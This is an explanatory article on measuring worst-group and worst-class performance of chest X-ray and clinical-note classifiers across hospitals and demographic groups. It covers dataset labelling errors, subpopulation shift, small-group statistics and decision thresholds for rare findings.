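# Worst-group and worst-class performance of clinical classifiers on chest X-rays and clinical notes from several hospitals

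## The datasets, the prediction tasks and the patient groups

A clinical classifier is a program that takes in data about a patient and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of diagnoses or outcomes. Researchers have built many of them for chest X-rays and for the free-text notes that doctors and nurses write in patients' records. They usually judge a classifier by its average performance over a test set. That average can be high even when the classifier performs poorly on one hospital's patients, one demographic group or one diagnosis, because those patients may be too few to change the average much. Researchers who study worst-group and worst-class performance try to identify the patients on whom a classifier does worst and to improve its accuracy for them.

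Most of this work uses the same few public datasets. The results depend heavily on where the patients came from and who or what labelled the images.

### What goes in and what comes out

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical X-ray classifier, a neural network that takes in one X-ray, shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, and outputs 14 probabilities. Twelve are for abnormalities such as pneumonia, a fracture or fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), one is for "Support Devices" such as tubes and pacemakers, and one is for "No Finding", meaning no disease on the image. If a patient has both a front and a side view, the classifier keeps the higher probability for each finding. To turn a probability into a yes or no, someone must choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive.

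Classifiers for clinical notes have the same form as those for X-rays. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used one that estimates the probability that a patient will die. Its input is the text from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, converted to scores for 5,000 terms. A term scores high if it appears often in that patient's notes and rarely in other patients' notes.

Training either kind requires examples with known answers. The training program compares the network's output on each example with the answer and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the truth. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. Each example has equal weight, so patients who make up 1% of the data supply 1% of the terms in the average.

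### Four X-ray collections and one collection of notes

Four large public collections of chest X-rays dominate the field, and each comes from a single hospital.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, US | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, US | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 |
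| NIH ChestX-ray | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, US | 1992–2015 | 108,948 (later version: 112,120) | 32,717 (later version: 30,805) |
| PadChest | Hospital Universitario de San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | about 67,000 |

The hospitals see different patients. MIMIC-CXR holds images of people who came through an emergency department, while CheXpert mixes inpatients and outpatients. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the four collections into a common format, kept only the frontal images and compared how often each label occurs. Pneumonia appears on 6.8% of the Boston images, 4.8% of the Spanish ones, 2.4% of Stanford's and 1.3% of the NIH's. "No Finding" ranges from 9.0% at Stanford to 53.7% at the NIH. Some of that spread reflects real differences in who gets an X-ray at each place, and some probably reflects the labelling, because the hospitals'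 reports differ and three teams wrote the labelling procedures.

These collections are old for the field but still in use. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), for example, uses MIMIC-CXR as its main dataset, with a newer set of 26 labels that other researchers have since expanded to 40.

The usual source of clinical notes is MIMIC-III, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues compiled from the intensive care units of the same Boston hospital and described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). It covers 38,597 adult patients between 2001 and 2012, many of whom were admitted more than once, and 11.5% of the adult admissions ended in death in the hospital. The records include progress notes, discharge summaries and written interpretations of scans. A successor, MIMIC-IV, has about 364,627 patients according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on access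 to clinical data, but they also come from Beth Israel Deaconess. The MIMIC notes therefore cannot be used to test how a notes classifier performs at a second hospital.

### Labels from radiology reports

The makers of the public datasets took their labels from radiologists' original reports, because having radiologists re-examine several hundred thousand images would cost too much. For most images, they used software to extract the labels.

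The software of Irvin and colleagues, which many later projects adopted, works in three stages. It first locates every mention of a finding in the report's summary, using a list of phrases that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, uncertain or negative by rules about the grammar of the sentence. For example, "no evidence of" makes a mention negative, and "cannot exclude" makes it uncertain. Finally, it combines the mentions and marks a finding as positive for the whole examination if any mention of it is positive. One sample report describes old rib fractures, no consolidation, and a diffuse pattern in the lungs that could come from an atypical infection. The software marks fracture and lung opacity as positive, consolidation as negative and pneumonia as uncertain.

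The software assigns "No Finding" when it marks no abnormality as positive or uncertain, so a patient whose abnormality it misses counts as healthy. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, checked the phrase-matching stage against a radiologist's reading of 687 reports. Precision was 0.928 for pneumonia, meaning that about 93% of the mentions the software picked out were real, but only 0.382 for "No Finding". The team had sampled the reports to include plenty of every disease, so only 30 truly deserved the "No Finding" label, and precision should be higher among ordinary patients. The label is still a weak spot, and two of the four clinical tasks below consist of predicting it.

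Some disease labels are also wrong. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a lymphoma patient with a fever. The radiologist found no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the labelling software labelled the image as pneumonia. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels for the same paper and disagreed with a substantial number of them.

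In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) labeled the NIH images using two existing tools that spot disease names in reports and their own rules for discarding negated and uncertain mentions. They tested this method on 2,435 hand-annotated reports from a different collection. Precision was 0.90 overall but 0.66 for pneumonia, and overall recall (the share of true findings that the software caught) was 0.91. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27% of that collection's reports, then trained a neural network on those to label the rest.

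A classifier's measured accuracy on these datasets therefore depends partly on how well it reproduces labels that a program extracted from reports. Wrong labels may have little effect on an average over a hundred thousand images, but even a modest number can change the score substantially for a group of a few hundred.

### The 2023 benchmark and its clinical tasks

*Change is Hard*, by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang, Dina Katabi and Marzyeh Ghassemi at MIT, is the broadest comparison in this area. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets to compare 20 training methods by their accuracy on the group of patients or images that each model classified least accurately. Eight of the datasets are non-medical, including internet comments and photographs of birds and celebrity faces, and the other four are clinical.

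Each group consists of patients who share both an attribute and a true label. An attribute is a property other than the label, such as hospital, sex or race. Examples of groups are pneumonia patients from Stanford and women who died. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the attribute combines race (White, Black or Other) with sex, which gives six categories and, with two possible labels, twelve groups. The other two tasks have four groups each.

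| Task | What the classifier predicts | Attribute | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | "No Finding" | race by sex | 303,591 | 68,575 (22.6%) | 7,846 (2.6%) |
| CheXpert | "No Finding" | race by sex | 167,093 | 51,606 (30.9%) | 506 (0.3%) |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia | hospital | 338,134 | 299,089 (88.5%) | 574 (0.2%) |
| MIMICNotes | death | sex | 16,149 | 8,359 (51.8%) | 676 (4.2%) |

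CXRMultisite merges MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert so that the diagnosis can be predicted from the hospital for about 90% of patients. This design comes from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021). CXRMultisite is the only one of the four datasets with data from more than one hospital. MIMICNotes uses MIMIC-III, which comes from a single hospital.

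The smallest of the twelve CheXpert groups has 506 training images, whereas equal groups would have nearly 14,000 each. Only about a tenth of the images are labeled "No Finding", and the label is almost independent of race and sex, so this group almost certainly consists of the "No Finding" images from the rarest race-by-sex category. If the test set of 33,419 images has the same proportions, about 100 of them belong to this group, and one misclassified image changes the group's accuracy by about one percentage point. By the same reasoning, the smallest group in MIMICNotes should be the women who died.

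### The population as a mixture of groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out the mathematics that the benchmark uses. They treat the training population P as a mixture:

P = Σ α_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of patients within group g, and α_g is that group's share of the full distribution. The shares add up to one, and the smallest CheXpert group has an α_g of 0.003. When the classifier is put into use, the same groups may appear in different proportions, β_g instead of α_g. Researchers call this change subpopulation shift.

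Ordinary training minimises Σ α_g L_g, where L_g is the classifier's average loss on group g and α_g is the group's share of the training data. Misclassifying all 506 of those CheXpert images would lower average accuracy on the training data by only 0.3 percentage points, so ordinary training puts little weight on getting them right.

The alternative is to choose a classifier that performs well whatever the group proportions turn out to be, by making the highest possible value of Σ β_g L_g as low as it can be. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this highest value is the largest group loss, because the sum is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. If one group has a loss of 0.1 and another 0.6, every mixture of the two has a loss within that range, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the second group. The developer can therefore minimise the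 loss of the worst group, max L_g, without searching over infinitely many mixtures or guessing what proportions a future hospital will have.

The guarantee depends on a strong condition, that patients within each group look the same in use as they did in training. If age is one of the recorded attributes, a hospital with more elderly patients changes the proportions of the groups, but a different scanner changes the images within every group, and the guarantee no longer applies.

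### Four kinds of shift

Proportions can go wrong in more than one way. To separate the ways, Yang and colleagues suppose that an image or note x consists of core features, which are the evidence of the disease itself, and attributes a, which are everything else that varies. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

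The first factor is the medical evidence, which is assumed to be the same in training and in use. The second is the attribute term. It equals one when the attribute adds no information about the label beyond that in the core features, and exceeds one when the attribute is more common among patients with that label. The third is the class term, which is the overall frequency of the label.

In CXRMultisite, about 1.5% of images show pneumonia, and 90% of those come from a hospital that supplies only about 11% of all images. Ignoring the core features, the attribute term is roughly 0.9 divided by 0.11, or eight. Knowing only that an image came from that hospital raises the probability of pneumonia from 1.5% to about 12%.

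Each of the four basic shifts disturbs one of the last two factors:

- With a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, an attribute goes together with a label in the training data but not in use, and the classifier becomes too confident in that label whenever the attribute is present.
- With attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much rarer than another among training patients with the same label, and the classifier is less confident in the correct label for the rare one.
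- With class imbalance, one label is much rarer than another in training, and the classifier leans towards the common one.
- With an unseen attribute, a value that never occurred in training turns up in use, such as a new hospital, and the classifier has only the core features to go on.

The assumption about the first factor is a simplification for these datasets. If two hospitals' reports lead the software to assign different labels to the same image, the relationship between core features and label changes, and reweighting the groups will not fix that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for mislabelling and examined only one attribute at a time.

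They also measured how strongly each shift occurs. MIMIC-CXR shows mainly attribute imbalance. Its labels split about 60 to 40, but the largest race-by-sex category's share of the data is 27 percentage points above the smallest's. CheXpert has both attribute imbalance and class imbalance, with a label split of about 90 to 10. MIMICNotes has only class imbalance, since about one patient in ten died and sex is almost unrelated to death. CXRMultisite combines class imbalance, attribute imbalance and a shortcut. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, is 0.32 between hospital and pneumonia on CXRMultisite, 0.15 between race-by-sex and "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.03 or less on the other two tasks.

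None of the four clinical tasks includes an attribute that is missing from the training data. The benchmark tests that shift only on everyday photographs, so all its clinical scores come from patients at hospitals that also supplied training data.

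## How worst-group and worst-class scores are computed

Average accuracy, like average loss, is a sum over groups weighted by their shares α_g, here of the test set. If A_g is the classifier's accuracy in group g, then

average accuracy = Σ α_g A_g

The smallest CheXpert group has a share of only 0.3%, so it hardly affects this sum. Raising the group's accuracy from 50% to 75% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the average would vary by more than that between random test sets of 33,000 images. A developer who watches only the average therefore has no practical way to detect poor accuracy in this group.

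### Five scores from one table

The alternatives to the average all come from the same counts. Take an invented test set of 10,000 patients from two hospitals and a classifier that predicts pneumonia:

| Group | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, no pneumonia | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98% |
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Hospital B, no pneumonia | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
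| Hospital B, pneumonia | 900 | 810 | 90% |

In the formulas below, A_y is the accuracy over all patients whose true label is y, whichever hospital they came from.

| Score | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Σ α_g A_g | 9,480 / 10,000 | 94.8% |
| Worst-group accuracy | min A_g | lowest of 98, 30, 80 and 90 | 30% |
| Worst-class accuracy | min A_y | lower of 840 / 1,000 and 8,640 / 9,000 | 84% |
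| Balanced accuracy | mean of A_y over the labels | (84 + 96) / 2 | 90% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | mean of A_g over the groups | (98 + 30 + 80 + 90) / 4 | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues call the last of these "adjusted accuracy". It is the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set with the same number of patients from each group.

This classifier misses 70 of the 100 pneumonia patients at Hospital A. Worst-class accuracy is still 84%, because Hospital B has 90% of the pneumonia patients and the classifier does well there. A label's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of the groups with that label, so worst-class accuracy can never be lower than worst-group accuracy, and it can be far higher. The advantage of worst-class accuracy is that it requires no attribute data. When a dataset has no recorded attributes, Yang and colleagues treat each label as a group, which makes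 the two scores the same.

Defining groups by attribute (here, hospital) and label together shows that the classifier is least accurate for pneumonia patients at Hospital A. Splitting the patients by hospital alone would hide this and make Hospital A look like the safer place to use the classifier, because overall accuracy is 97.2% there and 84.7% at Hospital B.

Everyone in such a group has the same true label, so the group's accuracy is either a sensitivity (for patients with pneumonia) or a specificity (for patients without it). This accuracy depends on the decision threshold. A lower threshold would raise accuracy in both pneumonia groups and reduce it in the other two. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but it requires both positive and negative cases, so researchers compute it for all patients of one hospital or one sex. An AUROC pooled over several hospitals can be high because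 of a shortcut.

### Ordinary training on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

In 2023 Yang and colleagues reported these results for ordinary training on the two "No Finding" tasks:

| Task | Average | Worst group | Balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.9% | 50.2% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2% | 68.9% | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The figures are from the most favourable setting, in which the researchers knew every patient's attributes and chose the model settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. When they had no attribute data and chose the settings that gave the best worst-class accuracy on separate validation images, worst-group accuracy was 41.7% on CheXpert and 68.6% on MIMIC-CXR.

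CheXpert has the higher average score but a much lower worst-group score, 50.2%. The other scores show what kind of mistake the classifier made in that group. "No Finding" is the rare label on CheXpert, with about a tenth of the images. Let r be the accuracy on the rare label and c the accuracy on the common one. Then 0.1r + 0.9c = 86.9 and (r + c) / 2 = 72.8, so r is about 55% and c is about 90%. At those accuracies, about 39% of the classifier's "No Finding" predictions would be correct, which is close to the 37.6% that Yang and colleagues measured for the label with the lower precision. The worst group is therefore almost certainly one of the six "No Finding" groups, and its members are probably healthy people, about half of whom the classifier called ill.

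A false positive leads to unnecessary scans and worry. In a group of pneumonia patients, a score of 50% would mean that the classifier missed pneumonia in half of them, which is far more dangerous. How bad a worst-group score is therefore depends on which type of error it reflects.

The error rates are easy to misread on this task because "No Finding" is the positive label. Specificity is therefore the share of ill patients whom the classifier does not call healthy, and low specificity means missed disease. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, applied ordinary training to MIMIC-CXR and found lower specificity but higher sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients at the same threshold. The classifier called a larger share of ill Black patients healthy and a smaller share of healthy Black patients ill. AUROC did not differ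 significantly between the two groups, so comparing AUROC alone would have missed this pattern.

Label errors also make the scores harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling software had marked "No Finding", and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. A classifier that matched the radiologist on all of those patients would therefore score 64.1% against the software's labels. Some of the patients counted as healthy but classified as ill are probably ill. The problem is probably smaller on CheXpert, because in earlier checks against radiologists the software's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for this label was 76.9% on CheXpert reports and 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR reports.

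### Sampling error in small groups

A group's measured accuracy also depends on which of its members are in the test set. For accuracy A measured on n independent test cases, the standard error is √(A(1 − A) / n), and the 95% interval is about ±1.96 standard errors. With 100 cases and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval is about ±10 points. For the average over all 33,419 CheXpert test images, the interval is ±0.4 points. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because images of the same patient are not independent.

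Yang and colleagues give the CheXpert worst-group score as 50.2 ± 3.8, where 3.8 is the spread across three training runs with different random seeds. All three runs used the same test images, so the spread does not reflect the possibility that the hundred or so people in the smallest group were unusually easy or hard to classify.

Groups shrink quickly when attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives an example from a diabetes dataset with 5,000 test patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80.

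Picking the lowest of many noisy scores adds a bias. Suppose there are 12 groups of 100 test cases each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 75% in all of them. Each observed score has a standard error of 4.3 points. The lowest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is

75 − 1.63 × 4.3 ≈ 68%

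The expected highest score is about 82%, which is 14 points above the expected lowest, even though the classifier serves all the groups equally well. With 1,000 cases per group, the expected lowest score would be about 73%. Real groups also differ in size. The scores of the smallest groups vary most by chance, so these groups rank worst more often than their true accuracy warrants.

Many other common summaries of the differences between groups also overstate the true differences, especially when some groups have few members. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed this mathematically and by simulation in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) list the mean deviation, the maximum deviation and the variance across groups among these summaries. The size of the overstatement depends on how the patients are divided, so a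 developer cannot fairly compare the spread across two sexes with the spread across twelve race-by-sex-by-age groups.

A simple correction for the variance is to subtract the average squared standard error of the groups from the observed variance. The slides trace this method to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. In the example of 12 equal groups, the observed variance is expected to be about 19 squared points and the average squared standard error is also about 19, so the corrected variance is roughly zero, as it should be. Lum and colleagues developed a further correction that also gives the uncertainty of the result. When they applied it to one real dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant.

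On CheXpert, the worst group's accuracy of 50.2% is only about 5 points below the estimated 55% for all "No Finding" images together. If the worst group is the one with about 100 test images, chance could account for that difference. Balanced and group-balanced accuracy are also almost equal, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Both give each label half the weight and differ only in how they weight the race-by-sex categories within a label, so the classifier must perform similarly across those categories on average. Most of the drop from 86.9% to 50.2% therefore comes from poor accuracy on the "No Finding" label in general, and little of it can clearly be attributed to race or sex.

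For MIMIC-CXR, the same arithmetic gives accuracies of about 76% and 80% for the two labels. The worst group's accuracy is 68.9%, at least 7 points below either. Even the smallest MIMIC-CXR group should have about 900 test images, which gives an interval of roughly plus or minus 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the classifier probably does perform worse for some race-by-sex category.

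### Intervals, minimum sizes and fresh test data

Researchers usually estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping when there is no simple formula for it, as with AUROC. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this hundreds of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Zhang and colleagues resampled both the test images and their five trained models, so their intervals include variation from training as well as from the choice of test images.

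*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a typical current procedure. It computes AUROC intervals from 1,000 resamples within each group, and uses Wilson intervals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity because they are more reliable for small samples. If a classifier is right about 10 patients out of 10, for example, the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 100%.

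They then compare each group with all remaining patients and apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. For the 12 groups of 100 above, a group would have to differ from the rest by about 13 points, instead of 9, to count as significant. The correction prevents many false alarms, but a classifier that is 10 points worse for a small group would usually pass the test.

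A bootstrap interval around each group's score does not remove the bias of choosing the lowest one. Resampling makes that bias worse, because every resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. In the example of 12 equal groups, the average worst-group score over the resamples would be about 65%, further from the true 75% than the original 68%.

Some developers set a minimum group size. A group needs about 96 cases for an interval of plus or minus 10 points at 50% accuracy, and about 384 for plus or minus 5. According to *A structured regression approach*, analysts in practice leave out groups that are too small or merge them into a category such as "other". Leaving out a group can raise the reported worst-group score without any change to the classifier. A merged category, such as the benchmark's race category "Other", may combine patients with very different error rates.

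Where enough data exist, a better option is to build the test set around the small groups. *meval* (2025) presents a statistical toolbox for comparing groups. Its case study on MIMIC-CXR samples 35 positive images of each of 11 labels from each of the five largest racial groups, for a total of 1,757 images. With only 35 cases, a sensitivity of 50% would still have a confidence interval of plus or minus 17 points. Specificity for "No Finding" can be measured more precisely, because all the images with disease count towards it, roughly 300 per racial group. The study found a significant gap in this specificity between racial groups, reproducing an earlier result.

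Statistical models can also use data from larger groups to estimate a small group's score. *SureMap* (2024) describes two extremes, using each group's own mean, which is unbiased but noisy, and using the overall mean for every group, which is stable but wrong wherever groups really differ. *A structured regression approach* compromises by fitting a regression across all groups, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. However, such a model can miss a failure that occurs in a small group but in no larger one. In the invented table, a regression with one effect for the hospital and one for the label, weighted by group size, would estimate an accuracy of about 94% for the pneumonia patients at Hospital A, when the actual figure is 30%.

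The most direct solution to the selection problem is to identify the worst group on one set of patients and measure its accuracy on another. In the example of 12 equal groups, the new score would be 75% on average, because the bad luck that made the group look worst does not carry over. The chosen group may not have the lowest true accuracy, so the new score is on average equal to or slightly above the true worst. This method also takes more patients, because splitting an existing test set in half makes every interval about 40% wider.

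### The worst group, the gap or every group

A developer who has results for every group must decide what to publish, such as the worst group's score or the gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues link the worst group's score to minimax fairness, under which one classifier is fairer than another if its highest group error is lower. The gap corresponds to group fairness, which requires equal error rates across groups.

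The main argument for the worst-group score is that a developer cannot improve it just by making the classifier worse for other groups. A classifier with accuracies of 90% and 70% in two groups can close the gap by falling to 70% in both, but its worst-group accuracy stays at 70%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect on MIMIC-CXR when they used three training methods that penalise differences in predictions between ethnic groups and gradually increased the penalty. With a large penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity closed, so these classifiers would have ranked best in the experiment by gap alone. However, AUROC dropped substantially and calibration worsened, and no group benefited, since any rise in sensitivity came with a fall in specificity.

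A worst-group score is hard to interpret alone. If the worst group scores 70% and the others score 72%, the task is probably hard for everyone. If the others score 95%, something specific may have gone wrong for the worst group, and better data might fix it. Reporting the gap between the worst group and the others helps distinguish these cases. It also shows whether the classifier works as well for one kind of patient as for another, which patients and regulators may reasonably want to know.

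A gap between groups can come from differences in their patients, so it does not prove that the classifier is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible classifier generally scores differently across groups whose patients differ. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones at each of two hospitals. If 10% of patients are borderline at the first hospital and 50% at the second, its accuracy is 91.5% at the first and 77.5% at the second, a 14-point gap caused entirely by the mix of patients.

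Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled comparison, in which the analyst reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as the group in question and compares the group's score with the reweighted one. In the example the two scores would be equal, so the mix of cases would explain the gap. A serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the scores would also be equal if the classifier did poorly on borderline cases because its training data included too few of them. Equal scores therefore don't show that 60% is the best any classifier could do on those cases.

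Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting many measures for every group, including calibration, and argue that "not all gaps need to be corrected". Their main example is age. Their classifiers did much worse for older patients, who often have several illnesses and may be harder to diagnose. The "No Finding" labels were also least accurate for patients over 80, so label errors may explain part of the measured gap.

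A recent experiment supports reporting results for every group. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a network already trained on large numbers of chest X-rays, to predict eight labels on MIMIC-CXR. They resampled the test set so that the demographic groups were equally large and had the same disease rates, then reported how far each group's AUROC was from the overall one. The most complex method had the highest overall AUROC on all eight labels. For pneumonia it reached 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the simplest. But the complex method reduced the differences between racial groups only for some findings, such as lung lesions, and produced consistently larger ones for pneumonia, a pattern that a single worst-group score or an average gap would have hidden.

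A full table with dozens of scores will contain some alarming ones by chance, and a developer can choose to discuss only the reassuring ones. The best format is probably still a complete table that gives the number of cases, both error rates and an interval for each group, with the worst-group score as the headline. Readers can calculate the gap from this table, whereas the gap alone would not give them the individual scores.

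## Rare diagnoses and the decision threshold

Ordinary training on CheXpert gave an accuracy of about 90% on the common label and 55% on the rare one. A gap like this can appear even when a classifier has learned to recognise the rare condition well, because the usual decision threshold of 0.5 is too high for rare diagnoses.

### Why a threshold of 0.5 misses rare diseases

Suppose a classifier condenses an X-ray into a single score s, and a share π of patients have the disease. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a patient with that score is ill:

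P(ill | s) / P(healthy | s) = [p(s | ill) / p(s | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is the evidence in the image, measured by how many times as common the score is among ill patients as among healthy ones. The second factor is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image. If half of all patients are ill, the second factor is 1, and any evidence in favour of the disease lifts the probability above 0.5. If 2% are ill, the second factor is 1/49, and the probability passes 0.5 only when the score is more than 49 times as common among ill patients. A score that is ten times as common among them, which is fairly strong evidence, gives a probability of only 0.17.

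Ordinary training pushes a classifier's outputs towards the probability of each disease given the X-ray or note, which depends partly on the disease's prevalence. Low outputs for a rare disease are therefore often correct probabilities, and the mistake is to use 0.5 as the threshold for diagnosing it.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. In it, 2% of patients are ill, and scores are normally distributed with unit variance in both groups and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1.5 for ill ones. AUROC is then about 0.86, which is respectable for a chest X-ray classifier. The likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(1.5s − 1.125), which reaches 49, the ratio of healthy to ill patients, when s is 3.34. That score is 1.84 standard deviations above the mean for ill patients, so only about 3% of them score high enough.

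The table gives the results for 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, at three thresholds on the predicted probability.

| Threshold | Ill patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Precision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 (3%) | 4 (0.04%) | about 60% | 98% |
| 1.7% | 160 (80%) | 2,500 (26%) | 6% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 190 (95%) | 5,460 (56%) | 3.4% | 45% |

The classifier is almost useless at the 50% threshold, even though its average accuracy is 98%. A program that calls everyone healthy would be about as accurate. Lowering the threshold to 1.7%, without changing the classifier itself, raises worst-class accuracy from 3% to 74% but reduces average accuracy by 23 points. About 16 of every 17 patients flagged at this lower threshold are healthy.

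The best row depends on how harmful each error is. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) works this out for a doctor deciding which patients to treat for possible cancer. If a missed case is c times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging a patient with probability t of disease has an expected harm of 1 − t, and not flagging has an expected harm of c × t. The two are equal at t = 1 / (1 + c), so a threshold of 50% is right only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful. The 1.7% threshold is right if a missed case is about 56 times as harmful, which is plausible for a collapsed lung but much less so for an old rib fracture.

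### Rare findings are not always hard to recognise

Classifiers can rank rare findings better than common ones, although researchers often assume the reverse. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) divides the labels in the NIH collection into three bands by frequency. Across three network designs, AUROC rises from 0.73–0.76 in the most common band to 0.81–0.83 in the rarest. The most frequent label, "Infiltration", a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, is also the hardest, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Several of the rare findings look distinctive.

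Scores based on precision look much worse. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) reports mean average precision of 0.28 to 0.52 in a competition on common and rare chest findings. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision over all thresholds, and for random guessing it equals the prevalence of the finding. A low value for a rare finding is therefore partly due to its low prevalence, although the organisers also blame wrong labels, poor calibration and the limits of X-rays.

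Performance on rare findings is also hard to measure. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), a comparison across several countries, some findings had 3 to 21 positive examinations in a test set. With three positives, measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The paper set its thresholds to reach 95% sensitivity, where precision for a rare finding is barely above its prevalence. In the invented example, precision is 3.4% and prevalence is 2%.

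### Who gets missed among patients with rare findings

Whether a better threshold rescues these patients in practice was the subject of a July 2026 study. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, counted the patients with rare findings whom a classifier left below its threshold, and did so separately by sex, age, race and insurance. ("Tail" refers to the long tail of rare labels in these datasets.) They used two collections:

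- VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Vietnam, has 15 labels. The five rarest account for only 56 positive labels among 1,500 test images, between 3 and 19 each.
- MIMIC-CXR, with the expanded set of 40 labels, has 13 rare ones. They account for 2,889 positives among 78,946 test images, between 48 and 454 each.

The team trained the same network with ordinary training and with methods that gave more weight to rare findings or to rare combinations of finding and patient group. For each finding, they then chose the threshold with the best F1 score on validation images. F1 balances precision against sensitivity, so this choice already avoids the worst effects of a 0.5 threshold. The network with ordinary training still missed 66.5% of rare findings on VinDr-CXR and 85.9% on MIMIC-CXR.

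Next they kept the scores of the classifier that had given extra weight to rare combinations and changed only its thresholds for the rare findings. Each new "tail-aware" threshold maximises sensitivity in the worst group while keeping precision at or above 5%. The table shows the share of rare findings missed before and after the change.

| Patients | VinDr-CXR, F1 threshold | VinDr-CXR, tail-aware | MIMIC-CXR, F1 threshold | MIMIC-CXR, tail-aware |
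|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst sex | 50.7% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst age group | 63.3% | 13.3% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst racial group | not recorded | not recorded | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst insurance group | not recorded | not recorded | 90.2% | 81.9% |

The ranking of the patients is identical before and after, so AUROC and average precision could not have revealed any of this improvement.

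The VinDr-CXR figures are uncertain. After the change, even the sex with the higher miss rate has a lower rate than all patients combined, which could hardly happen if both figures covered the same people. The likely reason is that only 49% of the test images have a usable record of sex. Only 31% have a usable record of age, so the age comparison rests on about 17 positive labels if patients with rare findings are typical in this respect. The improvement also comes mainly from three findings. Missed calcifications, for instance, fell from 17 of 19 to 3 of 19, while the miss rate for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) changed little. The overall fall of about 20 percentage points is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from 4 to 35 points.

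MIMIC-CXR has far more cases, but the tail-aware thresholds helped less there. Average precision for its rare findings was only 0.067, against 0.558 on VinDr-CXR, and changing the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking. GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, missed 88.8% of rare findings at the F1 thresholds and 80.6% at the tail-aware ones. With tail-aware thresholds, ordinary training missed 77.3%, and two methods that weight the loss towards rare or positive labels missed about 73%.

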